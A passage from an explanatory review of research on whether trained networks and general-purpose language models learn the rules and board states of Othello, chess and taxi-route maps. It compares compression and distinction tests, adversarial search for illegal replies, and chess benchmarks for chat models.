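Results on the Manhattan street map were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on directions for taxi rides, and all three produced a legal turn almost 100% of the time. The networks trained on shortest routes and on shortest routes with simulated traffic scored 0.10 and 0.05 on compression, and none of their routes stayed valid when half the turns were replaced. The network trained on random walks scored 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall on distinction, but 0.50 on compression. That last score rose to 1.00 when the continuations were only one turn long, so the inconsistencies appeared only over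 longer sequences. When 75% of turns were replaced, 74% of its routes stayed valid under random detours and 51% under adversarial ones.

### How the threshold affects the scores

The distinction and compression tests both depend on ε, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the threshold as ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues varied it for the taxi networks. These are the results for the network trained on random walks:

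| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold allows almost every turn, so the network rarely fails the compression test. But it also allows turns that are legal only from a different intersection, so distinction recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes the network's map coherent. No row of the table is perfect, which supports this conclusion, but at ε = 0.0001 all three scores are fairly high, and the network looks much better in that row than in the first. The conclusion is more secure for the other two taxi networks, because their distinction recall never exceeds 0.34 at these thresholds.

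They did not report the same comparison for Othello. The choice of threshold would probably matter little for the random-play network. Even with 20 legal moves, its ideal prediction gives each of them 5% and illegal moves almost nothing, so any threshold between the two gives about the same answer. The expert network has no clear gap between legal and illegal moves, because many poor but legal moves will have probabilities near or below 1%.

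The untrained network's score shows that compression is sensitive to small differences in probability. A network that gave each of the 60 squares the same 1.7% probability would allow every sequence and score 1. The untrained network scored 0.00, probably because its random weights give some squares a probability just below 1% after one transcript and just above 1% after another.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) defines compression precision as the fraction of continuations that pass, so a pair with 29 of 30 continuations passing would score 0.97 there and 0 under the original rule. It reports that training a network to predict several tokens at once improves the score on taxi routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports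 a compression score of 0.71 for a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state.

Researchers can avoid the threshold by asking for the board directly, as Walker and Lyons do for chess. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) also asks a model to write out the chess position after a series of moves, then compares the legal move sequences from the written position with those from the true one. A misplaced piece therefore counts as a larger error when it changes many possible continuations. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but a model may track the position and still fail to write it out in the right format.

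### The finite-automaton assumption

The automaton needs a finite number of states. Othello meets this requirement, and so does chess, as long as the state includes castling rights and the other facts that the arrangement of pieces doesn't show. Two chess transcripts that reach the same arrangement but leave different castling rights are a bad pair for the compression test because they end in different states.

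The assumption rules out some other subjects. For example, no finite automaton can describe a language in which brackets nest to any depth, because tracking how many are open takes unlimited memory. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* notes that its definition of soundness doesn't have this restriction, since it requires only a way to determine the valid continuations of each sequence. Vafa and colleagues call the restriction the main limitation of their work, though they expect the ideas behind the two tests to carry over.

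### What a model of expert games should allow

A model that predicts expert play well gives almost no probability to legal moves that are blunders, and the distinction test counts any legal move with a probability below 1% as illegal under the model.

This limits the recall that even a perfect predictor of expert play could reach. Suppose the predictor tracks every board exactly but gives only half of the legal moves a probability above 1%. If the true boundary consists of randomly chosen legal sequences, the predictor will allow about half of the one-move sequences and a quarter of the two-move sequences. The expert network's recall of 0.27 is therefore compatible with quite good tracking of the board, but does not demonstrate it.

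Compression has a less obvious version of this problem. In a random-play game, the next move depends only on the position, so an ideal predictor gives the same probabilities however the players got there. In an expert game, the order of moves can also reveal something about the players, such as which openings they have studied. An ideal predictor would use this information, so it could correctly make different predictions for two transcripts that reach the same board. Some moves would then be above the threshold after one transcript and below it after the other.

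The detour test is fairer to the expert network because it has no threshold and a network only has to produce one legal move per turn to pass. The expert network still fails, so the other tests' definition of "allowed" doesn't fully explain the difference between the two networks. But the detours also lead to positions that experts would rarely reach, so the test can't separate the effect of poorly learned rules from that of unfamiliar positions.

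### Different boards with the same legal moves

A high distinction score does not show that a network separates every pair of boards. The Othello test used pairs of different boards with the same number of moves played, and such boards usually differ in their next legal moves. The test was motivated by pairs that have the same legal moves now but different ones later, and these were probably rare.

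Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five kinds of network on Othello games, then trained them further on small datasets that gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. A network that bases its new predictions on the board should treat two transcripts alike if they reach the same board, and should tell different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without the earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

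All five kinds of network were more likely to confuse two boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The networks seem to have kept mainly the information they needed for the next prediction.

This does not contradict the near-perfect scores of Li and colleagues' random-play network. The 2025 experiments measure what a network learns from a little extra training, not which continuations it allowed beforehand. They also used weaker networks, whose top-ranked move was legal in only about 90% of positions.

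### Low compression with an accurate map

Low scores on these tests do not prove that a network lacks an internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the taxi network trained on random walks, which had scored about 0.5 on compression. The network's activations identified the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The routes in each pair ended at the same intersection and had the same destination.

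The errors came later, during the continuations. The researchers kept the same pairs of routes and moved only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand over the same range. The activations still identified the right intersection at the end of both routes in 419 of 420 cases.

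Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the network stores about 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and a similar pattern for another intersection can replace it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Adversarial detours produce such rides because the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination.

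To test whether weak position signals caused the failures, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of adversarial detour rides that reached their destination rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, but the network still failed the compression test on about three pairs in ten, so the weakness that this correction repairs does not account for every failure.

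A smaller taxi network showed the opposite combination very early in training. It scored 0.40 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. It had become consistent, as the Connect-4 model is by design, before it became correct.

The expert-trained Othello network could have a problem similar to the taxi network's, in that it may represent the board mostly accurately but use that representation unreliably in unfamiliar positions. We would expect its scores on continuations and detours whether or not it has this problem.

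## Opponents that search for an illegal reply

A network is unsound if it follows even one valid transcript with an illegal move, so a low average error cannot prove that it is sound. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity searched for such counterexamples. Their program plays White, making only legal moves, against a chess network that answers as Black with its most probable move. The program succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or declares the game over too early. A failed search does not prove that the network is sound, because a better opponent might have found an error.

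### What a learner can get from examples

Balogh and Jelasity test only soundness because of Gold's 1967 theorem. The theorem concerns a learner that knows a list of possible languages and sees the strings of one of them, one after another. The learner succeeds if its guess about the language eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

Suppose each language on the list contains strings of the letter a up to some maximum length, except for one language with no maximum. A learner that always guesses the smallest maximum consistent with the examples will keep changing its guess forever if there is no maximum. A learner that guesses there is no maximum may be wrong forever, because no later example can contradict it.

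Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any list of infinite languages, an algorithm can eventually produce only valid new strings. But according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), their algorithm's output comes from an increasingly small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a generator that produces only strings of even length. Its output can always be valid and still miss infinitely many strings. Allowing some errors can change how much of the language a generator can cover. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages permits that combination but no stricter one.

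These theorems have limited bearing on a single game. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) notes that a learner can identify the language if the list of candidates is finite. If no game exceeds 150 moves, the maximum in Balogh and Jelasity's training data, only finitely many sets of legal games are possible. In principle, a learner could therefore identify chess up to that length, though it might need far more games than anyone could generate. In addition, the algorithm in the basic generation theorem chooses which strings to produce, whereas an opponent can force a network into positions it would have avoided.

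### Five ways to choose White's move

After a transcript h, the program gives each legal move a a score f(a) and plays the move with the highest score. Balogh and Jelasity compare five rules:

- The illegal-reply rule looks for the move after which some illegal reply is most probable. If b is a reply by Black and L(h, a) is the set of legal replies, then f(a) = max p(b | h, a) over all b not in L(h, a).
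- The board-probe rule chooses the move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate.
- The least-expected rule uses f(a) = −p(a | h), as in adversarial detours.
- The random rule picks any legal move.
- The preferred-move rule uses f(a) = p(a | h), so the network in effect plays both sides while the program keeps White's moves legal.

The illegal-reply rule can miss an error that is only one move away. Suppose White has two legal moves. After the first, the network assigns a probability of 20% to its most likely illegal reply and 45% to its most likely legal reply. After the second, these probabilities are 10% and 9%. The rule picks the first move because 20% is more than 10%, and the network replies legally. The second move would have produced an illegal reply immediately. The rule's success rates are therefore a lower bound on what a more thorough search could achieve.

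### The 24 networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained one network for each combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Each network has the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three of the data sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random-play games. The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 games from Millionbase, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

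The usual next-token objective trains a network to predict the move that came next in the game. The uniform target trains it to give equal probability to every square from which the player can move a piece, and then to every square that piece can reach. The rule engine supplies these targets, which mark all the legal choices at each step. Gold's theorem concerns learners that are given only valid examples, so it does not apply to this training.

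Either objective can be used with or without a joint probe, which makes four training setups in all. The joint probe is a linear board probe that trains together with the network, so the network is trained to make the board readable by the probe as well as to predict moves.

On ordinary test games, the next-token networks trained on the three largest data sets chose legal moves between 99.77% and 99.86% of the time, while those trained on 500,000 games did so about 96% of the time.

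Greedy decoding and all of White's rules except the random one are deterministic, so the researchers used 1,000 different ten-move openings from each network's training data to vary the games.

### Success rates

The table gives the percentage of games in which each next-token network failed.

| White's rule | Random play, 500,000 | Random play, 2 million | Random play, 10 million | Lichess, 16 million |
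|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal reply | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 | about 39 |
| Board probe | 88.6 | 77.9 | 54.1 | about 6 |
| Least expected | 94.6 | 84.1 | 51.6 | about 7 |
| Random | 95.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| Preferred move | 41.9 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 28.7 |

The first three Lichess figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the rounded increases that the paper reports for unfamiliar openings.

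None of the 24 networks is sound. The network trained on 10 million random-play games chose a legal move 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games, but it failed in 97.2% of games against the illegal-reply rule. The Lichess network failed much less often against that rule, but its failure rate rose to 48.1% against a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity then trained another 24 networks with the Llama design. The one trained on Lichess games with the next-token objective failed in 65.9% of games against the original rule.

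The least-expected rule was no better than random moves against the networks in the table. The researchers suggest that moves to which a network gives a low probability are mostly random to it. Leading a network into unfamiliar positions evidently finds errors less effectively than searching for them directly.

Against random moves, the 10-million-game random-play network failed far more often than the Lichess network, but with the preferred-move rule it failed less often. The reversal is due to false endings, in which a network ends the game too early. These made up 21.2 percentage points of the Lichess network's 28.7% failure rate, while illegal moves made up only 3.0. For the random-play network, the figures were 9.2 and 6.0. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules require it, because players resign, agree to a draw or run out of time. A network that predicts an early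 ending may therefore be imitating its training games correctly, even though the test counts it as a failure.

The illegal moves also differed by training data. Networks trained on random play or with the uniform target had the most trouble with king moves, while next-token networks trained on the large sets of human or engine games had the most trouble with pawns. Moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece clearly indicates a mistake about the board, but most errors were of other kinds, such as choosing a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check. These could come from a mistake about either the board or the rules.

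### Failures per game and errors per move

These percentages count failed games, not wrong moves. Each game stops at the first failure, which allows a simple conversion:

failures per reply = share of games that fail ÷ average number of replies per game

With the preferred-move rule, the Lichess network failed in more games than the 10-million-game network mainly because its games were longer. Games against the Lichess network lasted 84.8 moves on average after the opening, about 42 of which were the network's replies, which gives a failure rate of about 0.68% per reply. Games against the 10-million-game network lasted 46.7 moves, or about 23 replies, which gives about 0.74%.

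The 10-million-game network failed on about 3.8% of its replies against the illegal-reply rule. This is not its error rate in ordinary play, because White was choosing positions where an error was more likely.

### Why the uniform target can make greedy play worse

The uniform target, which trains a network on the complete set of legal choices, raised the Lichess network's legality on ordinary test games from 99.85% to 99.98%. But with the preferred-move rule, it also raised that network's failure rate from 28.7% to 89.7%, and the 10-million-game network's from 17.2% to 90.0%.

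Balogh and Jelasity attribute much of the weakness to game length. They removed games longer than 150 moves from the training data, and many networks suddenly became unreliable once a test game passed that length. They also found that networks trained with the uniform target usually lasted longer before failing, and they consider this target better for learning the rules.

Their results against random moves help explain how the uniform target can have both effects. The "other" column below is the overall failure rate minus the rates of the two kinds of failure the paper counts separately. All figures except the lengths are percentages of games.

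| Training data | Objective | Failed | Illegal move | False ending | Other | Average moves after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play, 10 million | Next token | 67.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 41.6 | 106.5 |
| Random play, 10 million | Uniform | 87.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 131.3 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | Next token | 14.9 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 51.8 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | Uniform | 91.3 | 17.8 | 2.3 | 71.2 | 129.1 |
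| Lichess, 16 million | Next token | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 50.4 |
| Lichess, 16 million | Uniform | 91.4 | 15.1 | 1.6 | 74.7 | 131.7 |

The "other" failures are most common where games last longest. Games against uniform-target networks averaged about 140 moves, including the ten opening moves, so many probably passed 150. Most of the "other" failures may therefore be malformed moves beyond the training length, although the paper doesn't identify them as such. If the "other" failures are excluded, the uniform target cuts the failure rate for the random-play data from 25.7% to 11.8%, but still raises it for Lichess, from 7.3% to 16.7%.

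The paper also doesn't explain why the games last so long. A likely reason is that the uniform target trains the network not to favor winning moves, whereas a network trained to predict good moves can checkmate a random opponent quickly.

Even random-play data may be biased toward moves that end the game, because the researchers discarded the longest games. Suppose only one in three random continuations from a position would finish within 150 moves. After the long games are removed, an immediate checkmate will be three times as common as in unfiltered random play. A next-token network can learn this bias, and greedy decoding will then tend to choose the checkmate. The uniform target removes the bias because it gives every legal move the same probability, however the game continued.

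Small errors in probability may also matter more with the uniform target. If ten start squares are correct, each should get 10%, so an illegal square with 11% would rank first. A network trained on strong play may give 50% to one good move, which leaves a much larger margin for error. Like the explanation based on checkmates, this is an inference from the training targets, not a finding of the study.

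Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after 150 moves as evidence that the networks do not use an abstract representation of the board that works at any game length. However, a GPT-2 network learns a separate set of numbers for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusts the numbers for places beyond the end of the longest training game. A network could therefore track the board and still fail in longer games. Llama networks encode place in the sequence differently, and some of them kept making legal moves after move 150, which supports this explanation.

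### Does the network use the board that a probe reads?

If a network uses the board that a probe reads, positions that increase the probe's errors should also lead to more illegal moves. The board-probe rule did increase those errors, but it defeated the 10-million-game network less often than random moves did. That network's illegal moves also rarely matched the probe's mistakes. Only 14.4% of them would have been legal on the probe's board, compared with 57.5% for a network trained on the small Millionbase set.

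The joint probes provide a second test. With the three largest data sets, they read almost every square correctly, compared with 94% to 97% for probes trained afterwards. But adding a joint probe did not make the 10-million-game network's play more reliable. Its failure rate against the illegal-reply rule was 97.6% with the probe and 97.2% without it. The Lichess network's failure rate fell slightly, from about 39% to about 35%.

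Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change to the last layer's activations that would improve the probe's reading with the change that would improve the move prediction. The directions of the two changes were almost perpendicular, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1 (1 is exactly perpendicular). They conclude that the probe and the move predictor rely on separate parts of the activations.

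This comparison is weaker evidence than the attacks. With the next-token objective, the second direction depends partly on which legal move the player chose, which the board does not determine. The directions could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if the network used the board to work out which moves were legal. Also, when a joint probe is almost perfect, little error is left to define the first direction.

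Overall, the study finds that board states read by probes have little causal role in most of these networks. This evidence comes from linear probes on the last layer, just before the network makes its prediction. The networks may use the board state in earlier layers, where other researchers have changed networks' moves by editing the board representation.

### Random play against human and engine games

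Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on random play outperformed their network trained on expert games, but it had far more training games. The chess study compares training on random play with training on Millionbase, using 500,000 games for each.

At this size, neither kind of data has a clear advantage. Against random moves, the next-token network trained on random play failed in 95.4% of games and the Millionbase network in 82.3%. With the preferred-move rule, the random-play network failed less often, in 41.9% of games compared with 51.3%. Most of these differences disappear after adjusting for game length. Per reply, the random-play and Millionbase networks failed about 2.4% and 2.5% of the time against random moves, and about 1.9% and 2.1% with the preferred-move rule.

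The Lichess network was much harder to defeat from familiar openings than the network trained on 10 million random-play games, although their training sets were similar in size, at about 1.1 billion and 1 billion moves respectively. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess network appears sound only because its preference for good moves keeps games close to its training data. When they began its games with 60 random moves, its failure rate against an opponent using the illegal-reply rule rose from about 39% to 86.4%. They did not test the random-play network from the same openings, so the two are hard to compare on unfamiliar positions.

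Random-play data does have an advantage when networks are tested on the full set of legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity compared this set with the moves to which a network gave at least 1% probability, dividing the number of moves in both sets by the number in at least one. By this measure, networks trained on random play matched the rules better than those trained on human or engine games, as in Othello. The uniform target narrowed the gap by training networks to give legal blunders the same probability as good moves.

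The choice of test therefore explains much of the apparent disagreement between the chess and Othello results. Training on random games helps a network recover the full set of legal moves, but a large collection of good games can be enough to find one legal move in familiar positions. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the amount of data probably explains much of the original Othello gap in top-1 errors. The game itself may also matter, but isolating its effect would require training chess and Othello networks on equal numbers of random and good games and testing them against the same opponents.

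## General-purpose language models playing by prompt

Most of the networks described so far trained only on game records, and the researchers usually knew exactly which ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models on large collections of text that they do not publish. The collections almost certainly include chess games, opening guides and explanations of the rules. Outside researchers cannot check a test position against the training data, so they can only estimate how closely the two match.

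A chess network outputs a move directly, whereas a chat model replies in ordinary text, and a program has to extract the move. Many newer models first generate thousands of tokens of reasoning, which the developer may hide from the user. A model can use this reasoning to write out the board and check candidate moves one at a time. The prompt can also include the board, whereas a transcript lists only the moves. An illegal-move rate for a chat model therefore means little without the prompt, the reasoning setting and the scoring rules.

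### A text-completion model in 2023

In September 2023, Professor Mathieu Acher published estimates of how well OpenAI's GPT models played chess. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), he rated one of them, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, at about 1700 on Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. For rough comparison, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) puts the average rating on the website Chess.com at 611 and, from its own test, rates OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 at 758 on its low setting.

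GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct output only the next move, without written reasoning, much like the networks trained on transcripts. A player can reach such a rating only by making legal moves most of the time. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call the result an anomaly because language models have generally struggled with chess.

A chat model of the same generation, GPT-3.5-turbo, did far worse when Pleiss and colleagues tested it in 2025, proposing illegal moves in 74.7% of their positions. But this test gave the model a written board and no game record, required an answer in a fixed format, and used many positions that players never reach. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't measure how much chess ability the chat model lacked. Kolasani and colleagues similarly note that early reports of strong play often relied on a few models and on favourable prompts, such as completing game records.

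### Moves or a written board

If the prompt contains only the moves, the model has to work out the board, as in the earlier tests. If the prompt contains the board, it does not. Researchers usually write the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line of text. The starting position is

rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1

The first field of a FEN string lists the board rank by rank from Black's side, with lowercase letters for Black's pieces, capitals for White's and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any en passant square and two move counters. Together, the fields determine every legal move, so a model that plays from FEN doesn't need to remember earlier moves. An illegal move therefore points to a mistake in reading the position, applying the rules or writing the answer.

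To locate a piece in FEN, a model has to account for all the letters and digits before it in its rank. Pleiss and colleagues add that a model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may split the strings for common positions into familiar chunks and those for unusual positions into small fragments. Some of the extra errors on unusual boards could therefore be reading errors. The study used only FEN, so it cannot separate reading errors from other errors.

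Other formats can give quite different results. Kolasani and colleagues had models play 30 games in each format against an opponent that chose random legal moves, and counted a draw as half a win. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% with a board drawn in chess symbols, 88.3% with a grid of letters and 95.0% with FEN. Scores for xAI's Grok 3 Mini hardly changed, at 61.7%, 63.3% and 63.3%. The symbol board also leaves out castling rights and en passant, so it does not always contain enough information to determine the legal moves.

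Adding the earlier moves to the prompt helped both models choose better moves. A move counted as a blunder if it cut the model's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Blunders fell from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's moves and from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok 3 Mini's. The history adds very little information that the rules require, so the models may have used it to check their reading of the board, or they may play better from a more familiar kind of text.

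### Lists of legal moves and second chances

In LLM Chess, a benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, the model can use each turn to request the current board, request a list of all legal moves, or make a move. By default it sees no earlier moves. It gets up to three attempts to give a valid response and up to ten exchanges to complete its turn, and it loses the game if it exceeds either limit.

Kaggle's Game Arena, which the data-science platform launched with Google DeepMind in August 2025, is stricter about the rules. It gives models no list of legal moves, so they must find legal moves themselves. A model forfeits the game if it fails four times to give a legal move on the same turn.

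Retries can hide a high error rate. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are illegal and each attempt is independent. With one attempt per move, the model would almost certainly forfeit a 40-move game by making an illegal move. With four attempts, the chance of failing on any one move is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance of forfeiting the game is about 6%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has misread the board may repeat the mistake. Even so, the share of games completed is a poor measure of how often a model's first answer is legal.

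Legal play is even weaker evidence that a model can apply the rules when the prompt lists the legal moves, because the model can copy one from the list. In LLM Chess, none of GPT-4 32K's 33 games ended because it failed to produce a valid move. But 97% of them reached the limit of 100 moves per side without a checkmate, even though its opponent moved at random.

Many models failed even with this help. Among models that scored above zero against the random opponent, those without special training for reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games by exceeding the limits on attempts or exchanges, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Another 35 models lost all their games this way. In 90% of its games, Claude 3 Haiku ran out of exchanges before making a move.

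Most of the individual mistakes were responses in which the program could not identify any action. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 122.70 of these per 1,000 moves, compared with 74.86 illegal moves. The error rate is therefore about 7 per 100 moves if only illegal moves count, and about 20 if unreadable responses count too. Some of the illegal moves came after the model had requested and received the full list of legal moves.

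Format errors can also hide a model's ability to play. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 58% of its games by breaking the limits and scored 32.3% overall. The researchers then used another model from the GPT-4.1 family to combine DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with those of two copies of GPT-4.1-mini into a single answer. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%. Part of the improvement may come from the GPT-4.1 models' choice of moves, but GPT-4.1-mini scored only 30.4% by itself.

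### What happens without the list

To measure the effect of the list, Kolasani and colleagues also ran games without it. In these games they replaced the symbol board with FEN, because the symbol board does not contain all the information the rules need. The fair comparison is therefore with the games that had both FEN and the list:

| Setting | o4-mini, low reasoning | Grok 3 Mini, low reasoning |
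|---|---|---|
| Symbol board, list on request | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| FEN, list on request | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| FEN, no list | 86.7% | 36.7% |

Removing the list lowered both models' scores. The paper's main text concludes that o4-mini did better without the list, but it compares the last row with the first, so the improvement includes the benefit of FEN. An appendix makes the right comparison. o4-mini's drop from 95.0% to 86.7% is two and a half points out of 30 games, which could easily be chance. Grok 3 Mini's drop is much larger.

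o4-mini also seems to have done worse when it had to ask for the list of legal moves. When the researchers put the list in the prompt, so that the model no longer had to ask, its score with the symbol board rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. It could get the same information in both cases, so its earlier failures partly reflect how it handled a conversation with several possible actions.

All these figures are game scores, which combine legality with playing strength. An illegal-move rate requires a test that records every first answer.

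### Familiar, unusual and random positions

Pleiss and colleagues gave each model a chess position in FEN, asked for the best move and accepted one answer. The model had no tools or list of legal moves. They warned in the prompt that an illegal move would count as a failure. The model had to give its move in both standard notation and UCI format, with an explanation of at most three sentences.

The test used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Unusual positions came from playing ten random moves on each side, and none appeared in the database. For random positions, a program placed the pieces on arbitrary squares. The table gives the percentage of answers that were illegal.

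| Model | Familiar | Unusual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The researchers collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the Gemini and Claude answers in March 2026. The last two rows show results for Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, both on their lowest reasoning settings. These results do not cover models released since then.

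The rows are also not fully comparable, because the GPT figures come from UCI answers and the other two from standard notation. In unusual positions, for example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave an illegal answer 21% of the time in UCI format and about 29% of the time in standard notation, even though each reply contained both answers. The parser rejects ambiguous moves in standard notation, so an answer that doesn't specify which of two knights moves fails even if either move would be legal.

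Another problem with Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate is that it reflects how well the model followed the answer format as well as how well it knew the rules. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random positions reached the limit because the model began reasoning in prose before giving the answer in the required format. Nearly all of these counted as illegal. Among the other 300 answers, 54.3% were illegal. The overall rate would have been about 33% if Claude had finished every truncated answer with a legal move, and about 73% if it had finished none of them with one.

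### The effect of check

Random placement also changes how hard it is to find a legal move. The player to move was in check in 54.0% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the unusual ones and 0.4% of the familiar ones. Check rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. In one random position, White was in check and could have escaped by moving the king. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, but both moves would have left the king in check.

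Positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of those where it was not (about two errors in 230 positions). Most of its remaining difficulty was therefore with the rules on check, which Marosi and Antal's chess networks also failed to learn without examples.

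When Pleiss and colleagues excluded positions involving check, every model still made more illegal moves on random boards than on unusual ones, so check does not fully explain the difference. GPT-4o's rate was 32.7% on unusual boards and 51.7% on random ones. The researchers conclude that the models do not reliably apply the rules on unfamiliar boards, since the rules are the same in every position. They also argue that checking a move's legality is a fixed procedure that gets no harder on a random board.

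That last claim is doubtful. The rules stay the same, but a player in check has to examine more possibilities before finding a legal move, and attacks are easier to overlook when the pieces stand on unusual squares. The researchers did not test human players on the same positions. They cite an experiment in which players detecting double checks in an unfamiliar notation made errors less than 1% of the time, but finding a legal reply on a crowded board is harder.

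Reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal on all three kinds of board. On unusual positions, it removed every illegal move that GPT-5 had made with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position, 11,800 for an unusual one and 17,000 for a random one. The study did not test Gemini or Claude at higher reasoning settings.

### Listing every legal move

Playing a legal move shows only that the model found one. In two other studies, the model must list every legal move, which also tests whether it can identify moves it would never play.

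*CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes one task that gives a position in FEN and asks for all the legal moves, and another that asks for the legal moves of a single piece. Models could not use tools. Their answers had to match the correct set exactly, so one missing or extra move made the whole answer wrong. This is a demanding standard. If a position has 30 legal moves and a model overlooks each one with a probability of 1%, it will return the complete list only 74% of the time.

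GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of the benchmark's questions about basic rules correctly. These cover 11 tasks of 100 questions each, including the two on legal moves, so it made about 30 to 40 errors. Even if every error was in the task of listing all legal moves, it must have given the exact list for more than 60 of the 100 positions. The positions came from puzzles and games, so this result does not conflict with its poorer results on randomly placed pieces.

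A rule engine gives reliable answers only if researchers query it correctly, and the answer keys for some neighbouring tasks do not quite follow the rules of chess. If the task is to list the squares a piece can move to or capture on, the expected answer for a pinned piece is an empty set. But a pinned rook, bishop or queen can often move along the line of the pin, and can even capture the attacker. A model that applied the real rules could therefore lose marks.

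Wen and colleagues also read wrong answers from GPT-5 and found that the model sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, then proposed an illegal move. To test how much such misreading matters, they added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the prompt for two other models. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. One task, which makes up 2.9% of the questions, asks for exactly this list, so a small part of the gain may come from copying the answer from the prompt. The rest of the gain suggests that both models had trouble extracting the board from FEN, which already contains everything in the list.

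Dionisopoulos and colleagues show a model a board as a grid of letters, name one piece and ask for all its legal moves. They give partial credit using the overlap measure that Balogh and Jelasity used, which divides the number of moves in both the model's list and the correct list by the number in at least one. The bishop on f1 from the earlier example can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If a model answers e2, d3, c4 and g2, three moves are in both lists and six are in at least one, so it scores 0.5, whereas the exact-match rule would give it zero.

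The score penalises both illegal moves and missing legal moves, so it measures soundness and completeness. Unlike R-precision, it doesn't give the model the number of moves to find.

### Training a model to make legal moves

Reinforcement learning can reward legality directly, unlike next-token training. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Mixture of Masters* applies this method to networks that imitate grandmasters, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters.

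The model was first trained on chess examples written in various forms. Reinforcement learning then used four tasks: finding a good move without a list of legal moves, listing a piece's moves, picking the best of five given moves, and picking the worst of five. For the first task, a chess engine ranked all the legal moves, and the model's score ran from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best.

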